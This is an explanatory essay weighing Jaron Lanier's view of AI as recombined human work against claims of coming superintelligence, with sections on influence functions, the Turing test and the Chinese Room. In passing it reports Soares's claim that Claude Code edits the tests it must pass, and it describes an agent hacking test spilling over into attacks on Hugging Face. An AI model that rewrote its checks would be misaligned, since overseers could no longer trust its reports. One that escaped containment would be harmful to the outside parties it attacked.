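# Does machine intelligence require understanding, and is superhuman AI a coherent idea?

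## What is the dispute about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do what people do by thinking, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or planning a route. Some AI researchers have long expected machines to overtake people at this kind of work, and some have worried about who would be in charge afterwards. Others think this expectation is based on a mistake about what the machines are. The dispute is partly about the meaning of words, especially "intelligence" and "understanding", and partly about facts.

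### Two pictures of the same machines

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, thinks of AI as human work recombined. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) explains this through machine translation. Researchers spent about three decades looking for a compact program that could translate with two dictionaries and some rules, and they failed. In the 1990s a group at IBM, among others, got usable results by collecting an enormous number of existing human translations and matching new documents against them phrase by phrase. Lanier argued that the translation service therefore depends on millions of human translators, whose work the company presents through a persona. He likes the technology but objects to the story that it amounts to a new being that will outgrow us. Pangambam's 2026 transcript of a recent conversation with Lanier on the science podcast *StarTalk* is titled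 "There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)".

On the other side are people who think that training has produced a new kind of capable agent, meaning a system that chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for this view at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*. He said engineers grow such a system, somewhat like an organism, rather than writing it line by line, and it ends up behaving in ways nobody intended. Ten thousand humans set down naked in the savanna, he said, would work their way up to nuclear weapons, and he thinks AI companies are trying to automate this ability to start from almost nothing. He expects the resulting machines to be indifferent to us, and he thinks that indifference is enough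 to kill us.

Some people at the companies hold this view. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, considered it the year's most candid statement from a leading lab about what its staff believe they are building.

### Intelligence, understanding, experience

Under a performance definition, intelligence is success at reaching goals across many tasks, whatever happens inside the system. Understanding is a grasp of what words or symbols stand for, good enough to use them correctly in new cases. Conscious experience is separate from both. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, as there presumably is for a person with a toothache.

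A chess engine shows how much these can differ. The program stores the board as numbers and lists the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on for many moves ahead. It scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always finds the strongest reply. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by roughly this method, and today a free program on a phone would beat any living player. The engine is superhuman at chess, meaning that it is better than the best humans at that task. It still does poorly on the performance definition, which covers many tasks, because it can only play chess.

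One might say that a chess engine understands chess in a limited sense. The value it assigns to a knight fits the way the knight moves, even in positions that have never come up before. But the engine can't adjust if it is told that knights now jump three squares instead of two. A programmer has to change the code, whereas a child who has played for a week adjusts after one sentence. Hardly anybody supposes that the engine has conscious experience, and its playing strength is no evidence either way.

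Understanding and experience can also exist without skill. The child understands the game but loses every time, and a cat presumably has experiences but can't play at all.

Chess, though, has fixed rules and a clear way to decide who wins, and people supplied both. Chess engines don't show whether a machine could run a company or a war without understanding, which is a much harder question.

Soares defined superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at every mental task. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, used the same word on the same stage for intelligence greater than the sum of what humans can do. Schmidt's standard is considerably higher, because a machine could beat every specialist alive, one at a time, and still fall short of all of them working together. The usual definition is close to Soares's, with "practically every" in place of "every".

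### How a language model comes about

People now argue mostly about large language models, which work quite differently from the chess engine. A large language model is a neural network, meaning a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, typically billions of them. Its makers usually train it in two stages.

In the first stage, the network learns to predict text. It receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave that word one chance in two, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The program shifts the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over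 an enormous amount of text. Nobody enters rules of grammar or the dates of battles, but a network that has picked them up makes better predictions, so they accumulate during training.

The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the term "artificial intelligence" was coined, hoped to describe human thought precisely enough to build it into a machine. In Mounk's interview *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright remarks that this turned out to be unnecessary, because engineers made AI models without knowing how the brain works. Wright still thinks that the models carry out the core functions of a human mind, though he grants that not everyone in the field would agree.

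In the second stage the model produces whole answers, and a person or a program scores them. A person may pick the better of two replies, while a program may check whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. This changes the target from predicting text, most of which people wrote, to producing whatever scores well, which could be something no human ever wrote.

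Soares and Schmidt disagreed about how to describe this technology. Schmidt said that it literally predicts the next word, that these systems are not intelligent, and that people set the objective. Soares said that Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, will try to edit the tests its program is supposed to pass to make them easier. Schmidt replied that if you told the system to do all the steps, it would, and Soares answered that this works only sometimes.

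Schmidt is right that people choose the score. But a program can pass its tests because it is good or because the tests are easy, so choosing the score doesn't guarantee that people get what they wanted. "Next-word prediction" still describes how the output appears, one word at a time, but no longer describes what the second stage of training selects for.

### Four denials

Someone who rejects the idea of superhuman AI may mean that it is incoherent, impossible, or unlikely, or that talking about it does harm. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

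The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest to calling superhuman AI incoherent. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes him as objecting to the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power, rising from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. Pinker says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others. If so, "more intelligent than any human" may be a bit like "more athletic than any animal", which sounds like a measurement even though there is no clear way to rank a cheetah against an elephant.

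Statistics bear on this as well as conceptual analysis, since one can check whether machines that do well at one thing also do well at others. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks they do. He adds that his case needs only the common-sense observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and that the series will continue. Even if Pinker is right, the damage to Soares's definition seems limited, because it goes task by task. It requires a long list of tasks and a best human at each, but no single quantity called intelligence.

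Someone who calls superhuman AI impossible accepts that the idea makes sense but claims that no machine could fit it. Supporting that claim takes a proof or something like a law of nature, such as a limit on what computers can compute or on what a system can learn from text that humans wrote. Years of failure wouldn't establish the claim, and one success refutes it for that task, as happened with chess. Remarks that sound like this claim can be weaker. Pinker writes that a system's knowledge of the world has to come from observation and experiment. This rules out omniscience, but people face the same limit, and a machine needn't be omniscient to outperform them. Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, told the museum audience that a chatbot is fundamentally a mathematical equation and that she found it hard to see one becoming so dangerous, at least in the short term. Yet when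 the host asked her whether superintelligence was real and within reach, she answered that anything seemed possible.

Whether superhuman AI is likely is an empirical question. Trends, failures and forecasts all bear on it, and an answer is of little use without a date. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the usual forecast into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI; this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task; and those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. He notes that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A skeptic can therefore accept the direction of all three claims while doubting their speed.

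A skeptic can doubt that AI is dangerous while largely accepting that it is capable. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, says extinction by AI is about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. By Mounk's account, Kaplan has also argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind.

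The complaint that such talk does harm concerns its effects on people, so the evidence has to come from places like research budgets, politics and the labor market. Lanier blames overpromising for the "AI winters", periods in which funding dried up and careers ended. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a more political complaint, that frightening scenarios may drown out the sober public discussion the technology deserves. Both complaints could be true even if superintelligence were only a few years away, because talk can do harm whether or not it is accurate. Lanier also calls AI a badly constructed idea, sometimes within a few sentences of saying that the talk does harm, so readers have to check which of the two claims each of his arguments supports.

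### Wang's post of November 2026

On November 22, 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own machine checks of the proof finished without errors, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as noting that no human yet fully understands it.

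Raj (2026) sets out much of Wang's reasoning in *Superintelligence is arriving*. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. Wang holds that those problems demand more intellectual ability than most engineers or business people need in their daily work. If models still couldn't do that work, he reasons, they must have lacked knowledge of the particular field, context and practical execution. He credits two years of progress on these with the advances in coding, cybersecurity and agents. Now that a model has helped with what may be the most demanding problem humans ever devised, he concludes that the remaining gaps are "no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

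ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports Wang saying that AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will be able to automate it. Each generation of models can then build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Wang finds it hard to imagine that people could keep control of this process if nothing constrained it. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as equally doubtful about controlling a system "1000x smarter" than humans, though he gave no unit for that figure.

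The argument relies heavily on the idea that intellectual tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, so that whoever can do the hardest task can do the easier ones once the practical obstacles are gone. Pinker denies this. Wang also changes the meaning of "intelligence." Under the performance definition, a system that fails at a task because it lacks know-how is less intelligent to that extent. Wang treats know-how as separate, so "intelligence" means raw reasoning power, and the gap could have closed only in that sense.

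Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed to the same weakness that day in reply to Elon Musk, who had taken the proof as a sign that superintelligence was already here. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange. LeCun wrote that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while cars that can drive themselves anywhere still don't exist after billions of hours of training data. Other users objected that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry passengers. LeCun's example counts against Musk's claim, at least if driving is a mental task, but much less against that of Wang, who claimed only that superintelligence was on its way.

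Wang answered his critics the next day. He wrote that leaders of other labs had said much of this before, and that his own point was that "this path is not inevitable". As evidence of good faith, he mentioned that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all labs to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than to self-improving AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, had already pointed out that Wang never said in his original post that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should step in. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise. She thinks that no superintelligence is coming and that the risk lies with the people who own the software, a view close to Lanier's.

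Wang has a stake in this question. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, notes that Meta expects to spend $135 to $145 billion on capital projects this year, largely because of AI, and a belief that superintelligence is near makes such sums easier to defend. But people who want to shut down the main project of Wang's laboratory can also use the post to support their case. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to that effect in September. A judge applying such a ban would need to know which systems count as superintelligent, and researchers have not agreed on a threshold.

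## What does Jaron Lanier claim, and how well does it hold up?

Researchers can't agree where superintelligence begins, and Lanier doubts that even "artificial intelligence" refers to a particular technology. In *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, Weyl and Lanier (2020) argue that "nanotechnology" refers to a measurable size, whereas "AI" refers only to tasks that people regard as intelligent, and its use changes over time. They note that software for transforming faces in photographs, called AI in 2020, was called image processing fifteen years earlier.

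Lanier has been making a case of this kind since 2000. It began with a forecast about software, but now relies mostly on four arguments that aren't forecasts, about translators, judges, priests and tools.

### The forecast of 2000

In *ONE HALF A MANIFESTO*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". People who hold them think that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that human beings are nothing more than such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. They also think that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity, and that faster hardware will lead to better software. They conclude from this that computers will soon overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020.

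His reply to that last belief was about engineering, and he asked readers to judge it separately from the philosophy. Hardware was doubling in speed for a given price about every year and a half, but software wasn't getting much better. It "breaks before it bends", so a small error can stop a whole program. It also piles up old code that later programmers have to work around. And many problems take far more than twice as long to solve when they double in size. Around 1990 his laptop needed an hour to index its files, while the much faster one he owned in 2000 had to run overnight. Someone would have to write the software that let computers start designing their own successors, and he saw no evidence that humans could. He expected people to be kept busy supporting computers instead, on "a planet of helpdesks".

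This was a good reason to think superhuman AI unlikely, but it no longer holds up well. Engineers never learned to write such software by hand. Instead, they use a training program to adjust a network's numbers, and the resulting network can handle misspelled and half-finished requests and write programs. Lanier did allow for "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and the training of large networks could count as one.

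Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose predictions Lanier had singled out, replied in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* that he agreed with at least one of Lanier's objections, the one about subjective experience. So someone can expect machines to overtake people and still think that experience is real and important.

### The translators

Lanier's translation example is an argument about money. A translation service constantly needs new examples from human translators, because news and slang change every day. According to Lanier, companies collect these examples without telling the translators or paying them. He concludes that the service is not a freestanding intelligence, and that an economy can't last if it pays fewer and fewer of the people it depends on.

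Lanier rejects the usual comparison between translators and the makers of buggy whips. Cars made whip makers unnecessary, so nobody feels that we should still pay them, but translation services still need translators' work even though their pay has fallen. He also rejects the reply that translators get free services in return. A musician who lives from gig to gig earns nothing in a week when a child is sick. People invented employment, savings and property to get through weeks like that, and free software doesn't provide the same security.

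His factual premise, that machine translation depends on the work of human translators, has held up surprisingly well even though the technology has changed. Large language models pick up translation while learning to predict text, rather than by matching phrases. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found more than 30 million translated pairs, in at least 44 languages, in the training text of PaLM, a Google language model whose makers had not deliberately given it translation examples. When they trained small models without this bilingual text, the models translated considerably worse, although the effect was smaller in the larger ones. Bigger models therefore seem to rely less on translators' work.

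But Lanier's conclusion about intelligence doesn't follow. A human translator also learned her languages from other people and would fall behind if she stopped learning new slang, yet nobody concludes that she can't translate. Where an ability came from doesn't determine whether a system has it. Lanier's argument is a reason to pay the people the system learns from, but under the performance definition it isn't a reason to call the system unintelligent.

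### The degraded judge

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a human judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Lanier pointed out in 2000 that a machine can pass either because it has become more like a human or because the judge has become less intelligent. In a 2023 interview with the website UnHerd, he applied this to OpenAI's GPT. He said that people who enjoy treating its output as the work of an alien mind can't tell whether they have lowered their own standards to make the machine seem smart.

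People do adapt to software. Lanier's example in 2000 was Americans who borrow money they don't need because credit-rating programs respond well to borrowers. His example in 2014 was recommendation engines. He thought Netflix's recommendations distracted customers from how few films it had to stream. If everyone's taste has formed under a system's suggestions, there is no unaffected population to compare with, so nobody can tell how much the system measures people's taste and how much it produces that taste.

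Lanier's argument works against the Turing test taken by itself, because the result depends on the judge as well as the machine. But he also told UnHerd that human stupidity and machine intelligence are logically indistinguishable. This stronger claim is wrong, because we can test the judge on cases where we already know the answer, just as we can check a thermometer in ice water.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, in effect ran such a check. Their participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which one was human. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, 23 percent of the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the person. If the judges had lost the ability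 to recognize a human being, they would have picked ELIZA about 50 percent of the time. A good part of the gap between 23 and 73 percent must therefore come from differences between the programs, although the judges may still have become lenient toward fluent text in particular, and passing for a person for five minutes is a narrow skill.

For some tasks the judge's standards hardly matter. The rules of chess settle whether an engine has given checkmate, and a computer can check a formal proof. Lanier's argument is strongest where people rely on impressions, for instance when they decide that a chatbot is wise or cares about them. He wrote in 2000 that we would be about as reliable at assessing superior beings as we are at assessing our dogs, and suggested a visit to a dog show to anyone who expected the arrival of superintelligence to be obvious. His argument is a good reason to distrust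 claims that superintelligence has arrived when they are based on how a conversation felt.

### Gods and priests

Lanier thinks many technical people rejected religion and then rebuilt it. They expect that after some threshold a new being will quickly gain supreme power, and they think everyone should be in awe of it. He says people have often given up their labor or freedom for a god when it was really the priests who benefited. In the same way, translators and others now contribute their work to "the AI", and most of the money goes to whoever runs the biggest computers. The belief therefore serves an elite, and he thinks a society should be wary of organizing its economy around it.

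Lanier still holds this view. In April 2025, *Nature* published a piece by him titled "The dangerous fantasies driving the quest for super-intelligent AI". In January 2026, the podcast Beauty at Work introduced a conversation with him by citing his claim that we have begun to worship our own creations. TechCentral.ie gives a blunter version from his StarTalk interview, that there are only people inside the black box and we keep it closed because we would rather have a deity than a workforce.

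Others have noticed the resemblance. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviews a book by the science writer Adam Becker that begins with the ambitions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, which include perfect health and immortality. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea of superintelligence to the Cold War. It describes the RAND Corporation, where strategists worked through nuclear war on paper, as the place where people learned to think of intelligence as pure calculation, apart from culture and politics. The essay includes Turing's test in this history, but the test is a poor example of RAND's influence because Turing published it in Britain in 1950, two years after RAND became an independent organization.

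Even if the history is right, it doesn't settle whether superhuman AI is possible or likely. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of where it came from. The atomic bomb, for example, sounded like the biblical end of the world. A small group of physicists worked on it in secret in the 1940s, and the governments that controlled it became enormously powerful, but none of this stopped it from working.

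The origins of a belief do matter in a more limited way. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence for it. Wang's confidence that superintelligence is arriving counts for little, given what Meta is spending on it, though this discount doesn't apply to evidence that other people can check. Lanier's confidence would have to be discounted too, since he works for Microsoft, which would like to sell AI as a tool. He explains in Pangambam's transcript that he has an agreement letting him criticize the company in public as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for it. The agreement helps, but he still has a stake in the matter.

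Whether the belief serves an elite is a separate factual question, and the answer seems mixed. The belief helps companies raise money, but it also motivated the bill from Sanders and Casar.

Weyl and Lanier define AI in political terms, as an ideology according to which a small technical elite can and should build technologies that become independent of most of humanity and eventually replace it. "Should" is open to political criticism, but "can" is a factual claim, and they dismiss it in half a sentence by calling any such replacement a mirage. They base this on AI's dependence on human data. They accept that a system can train itself without such data on precisely defined problems, like board games and certain scientific and mathematical problems, but they consider these rare and unlike the real world. That was a fair description in 2020, but it is harder to defend now that developers train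 models by reward on code and mathematics, where a program can score the answers.

### A tool, not a creature

Lanier describes his case as pragmatic. He says the way we describe a technology affects what we think we can do about it. If we picture an alien intelligence, he argues, we have no idea which regulation would be good or even how to define harm. If we picture people collaborating, we can ask whose work went into an answer and who decided to release the product. He considers the two pictures equally valid and recommends the second for what it lets people do. In a passage excerpted by Longreads from "There Is No A.I.", his 2023 essay in *The New Yorker*, he writes that the most pragmatic position is to think of AI "as a tool, not a creature".

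In the same passage, Lanier grants that we could design and run the technology badly enough to cause our own extinction. He told UnHerd that he wasn't against the "doomists", but that he had declined to sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought it still mystified the technology. In his 2014 thought experiment about swarms of killer drones, the drones are the problem whether teenagers or an algorithm sends them out.

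His best illustration is the Boeing 737 Max. Two of these airliners crashed because of a module that corrected the plane's flight path. Lanier blames what surrounded the module, such as how Boeing sold it, how much pilots were told and how they were trained. He expects something similar when a company releases a chatbot and tells people it is a companion they can trust.

Lanier's texts disagree about how much the danger of AI depends on how we describe it. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he writes that AI could do great harm through deepfakes, but only if we insist on mystifying it. In *The New Yorker*, he writes that the danger exists "however we think about it". The *New Yorker* version is more plausible, because someone can fake a video to swing an election without having any opinion about whether the software is a creature.

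He also alternates between recommending a way to describe AI and asserting facts about it. In "Oy, A.I.", Lanier (2023) first says his attitude is that there is no AI, then says that what people call AI is a mystification. He told UnHerd that language models contain no representation of ideas, a claim researchers can test. The benefits of thinking about AI in a certain way can't establish claims of that kind.

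A useful description can be false. People learning to shoot are told to treat every gun as if it were loaded. Most stored guns aren't, but the rule saves lives because treating an empty gun as loaded does almost no harm, while the opposite mistake can kill someone. Lanier's advice to treat AI as a tool should also be judged by the harm each mistake could do. People who treat a mere tool as a creature may trust it too much, or blame it for what its owners did. But if an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it, people who think of it as a tool may leave it running unsupervised. Either mistake could do serious harm, so his advice isn't as obviously cautious as the gun rule.

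For example, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's tests of AI agents' hacking abilities led to attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. A post on computer scientist Cal Newport's site, *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames OpenAI. It says the company took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and contained it poorly, all because it saw the hacking test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. The post compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate.

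That is close to Lanier's view, and it shows that someone can call AI a tool and still demand strong safeguards. But calling AI a tool doesn't help an engineer decide how strong those safeguards should be. To decide that, she has to predict what the system will do, including things nobody asked for. Lanier's frame seems workable as long as people don't take it to mean that a tool does only what its user intends.

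His claim about responsibility holds up better. SoylentNews' *Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI* quotes him in January 2026 as saying that some human has to be responsible for what an AI does, however autonomous it is. In 2000 he wrote that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." The demand is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on describing AI as a tool rather than a creature, since the law can hold an owner liable for what her dog does.

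Lanier takes a similarly practical approach to conscious experience. In 2000 he imagined each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around the beings that deserve consideration, and said that where to draw it is ultimately a matter of faith. He leaves computers outside the circle. He told UnHerd that anyone who cares whether people survive has to place that faith in people. This is a view about which beings to care for, so it doesn't rule out a machine that could outperform all of them.

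### Paying the people inside the box

Lanier calls his practical program "data dignity". When a model produces something valuable, a system would identify the people whose contributions mattered most, credit them and perhaps pay them. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) calls this missing system a "provenance calculation mechanism".

In his example from the *New Yorker* essay, quoted in *Jaron Lanier--There is no AI*, a parent asks for an animated film of their children in an oil-painted world of talking cats. The system might identify certain oil painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers as essential to the film. It wouldn't necessarily pay the billions of people from whose ordinary sentences the model learned grammar. Unions, guilds and similar bodies would bargain for the contributors, and the scheme might include more people over time. In Existential Hope's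 *The best AI future nobody is talking about*, he says he prefers this scheme to a universal basic income because the scheme could create new classes of creative people "instead of new classes of obsolete people". He also considers a universal basic income unstable.

Lanier has another reason besides fairness for tracing AI output to its sources. Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports him telling an audience that science depends on its chain of citations, and that we can't have a "core reality" without it. He would also like tracing to explain why a chatbot says something alarming, by naming the soap opera or piece of fan fiction it was imitating.

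All of this requires a way to calculate who mattered. The Existential Hope page points readers to research by Anthropic on tracing outputs to training data. Its main instrument is the influence function, an idea from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) brought to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The function estimates how much more probable a given answer would have become if training had counted one document a little more heavily. Retraining the model for every document would give the answer directly, but nobody could afford it. The estimate is

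I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is the document, and θ is the list of the model's adjustable numbers at the end of training. L(z, θ) is the prediction penalty on that document, and its gradient, ∇L(z, θ), lists how fast the penalty would rise as each number in θ increased. f(θ) is the quantity being explained, usually the logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer, and ∇f(θ) is its gradient.

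H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average penalty over all the training data curves when the numbers change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's push into a change in the numbers. Where the penalty curves sharply, the numbers move little, because moving them far would greatly raise the penalty on the rest of the data. The minus sign is there because training moves the numbers against the gradient, toward a lower penalty. The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

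In a toy model with a single adjustable number, if the document's gradient is −3, the curvature is 1.5 and the answer's gradient is 2, the influence is −2 × (1/1.5) × (−3) = 4. If the training set has a million documents, one extra copy of this one adds a millionth to its weight. That raises the logarithm of the answer's probability by about four millionths, making the answer about 0.0004 percent more likely. A payment proportional to that increase would be very small.

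### What tracing finds

A real model has billions of numbers, so H would have billions times billions of entries, too many for any computer to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that made the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion numbers. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents, so typical answers didn't come from splicing together a few memorized passages. The influential documents often just shared words with the question in small models, but in larger ones they were related in meaning, sometimes across languages.

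When a model played a role, the strongest influences were examples or descriptions of similar behavior, which fits Lanier's soap-opera explanation. But royalties based on influence would be strange, because a document's influence dropped to almost nothing if it mentioned two key phrases in the opposite order from the question and answer.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes, Bae and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger, while the answer to a mathematical question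 almost never did.

The models also drew on mostly different documents for different factual questions, whereas a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others. Many of the documents that helped with slope problems showed how to do a calculation, in formulas or code. The models seem to have learned a method from many worked examples, even when none of the examples contained the answer.

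This complicates data dignity. Lanier excludes grammar from payment because too many people contributed to it, and on this evidence reasoning is closer to grammar than to cat portraits. The system might be able to credit someone who recorded an obscure fact, but the thousands of people who posted worked solutions to algebra problems would each have a tiny claim, even though what they gave the model is arguably worth more.

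Even with facts, it is not obvious whom to credit. Chang, Rajagopal, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced the answers of a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers through more than 160 billion words and word fragments of training text. Their method was best at finding passages that had influenced the model's predictions, but an older keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential passages only made a type of answer or a common name more likely. Influential passages more often stated the fact as models grew and trained on more text, but anyone designing a payment scheme would still have to choose between rewarding those who stated the fact and those who influenced the model.

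Paying by influence also undervalues sources that repeat one another. If a thousand websites state the same fact, the model would learn it without any one of them, so each has close to no influence, even though together they may be indispensable. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a fairer rule. It averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors might have joined. Computing it exactly would mean retraining the model for an astronomical number of combinations. Collective bargaining through guilds, which Lanier already proposes, may work better, since a guild can negotiate for all thousand websites without knowing which of them mattered.

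So "made of people" correctly describes where a model's abilities come from, at least in the first stage of training. It also works as a basis for paying the people whose work the model learned from, but only for some outputs.

### Culture as a technology

Political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans make a related case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that large models are a new way for people to use what other people have learned, like writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy before them, and that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. A market price, for instance, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into a single number, which is useful even if nobody understands the whole.

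Lanier recommends his description mainly for its effects. Farrell and colleagues offer theirs as an account of what the models are, so evidence can count against it. They also don't need to claim that there is no AI or that anyone who disagrees has a religion. Their comparisons with print and markets make the technology sound far from harmless, given what both did to the societies that adopted them.

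Their version also exposes a gap in Lanier's. A large aircraft company is made up of people, and it can design an airliner, which no employee could do alone. So a collaboration of humans can still be superhuman at a stated task. Lanier says much the same when he calls this large-scale cooperation "even more glorious than having a big alien angel". At Brown, he described language models as doing statistics on word order and distance, and wondered why such a simple procedure works so well. He suggested that there may be more going on in natural language than we realize. If he is right, we can infer little about the procedure's limits from its simplicity.

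The comparison with print and markets fits best when a model answers a question from what people have written, and less well when it works as an agent, choosing each step without a person in between. A market moves only because people buy and sell, and a library does nothing on its own. By Soares's account, Claude Code sometimes edits the tests it is supposed to pass. With anything on the list from writing to democracy, a person would have to decide to cheat in that way.

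## Can something be intelligent without understanding?

A program can edit its own tests whether or not it understands what a test is. Since 1950, philosophers have argued about how well a machine can perform without understanding what it is doing. They have mostly discussed imaginary machines, so it is easy to lose track of what the arguments imply for real ones.

### Turing's replacement question

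Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began by asking whether machines can think, but called that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He thought that settling it by the ordinary meaning of "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

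Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment identified GPT-4.5 correctly far less often than that.

Turing's test covers only what typed conversation can show, and a machine gets no credit for being better than people at anything. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. A machine that thinks in a very different way from us might also fail. Turing granted this but wasn't troubled by it, because he treated passing as good evidence of thinking without claiming that every thinking machine would pass.

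The test also ignores how a machine produces its answers. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same goes for other people. He suggested examining the machine orally, as teachers do to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the machine has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would work instead, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.

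An examination like this shows whether someone can use words correctly in new cases. Understanding also involves knowing what the words stand for. Turing thought that few people would keep denying that a machine had this knowledge if it kept answering so well.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) denied that a computer could understand something just by running a program. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader knows without being told that the man didn't eat it. Schank's program could answer a question about whether he ate it because it contained a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that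 such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand stories. He had no objection to "weak AI", the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

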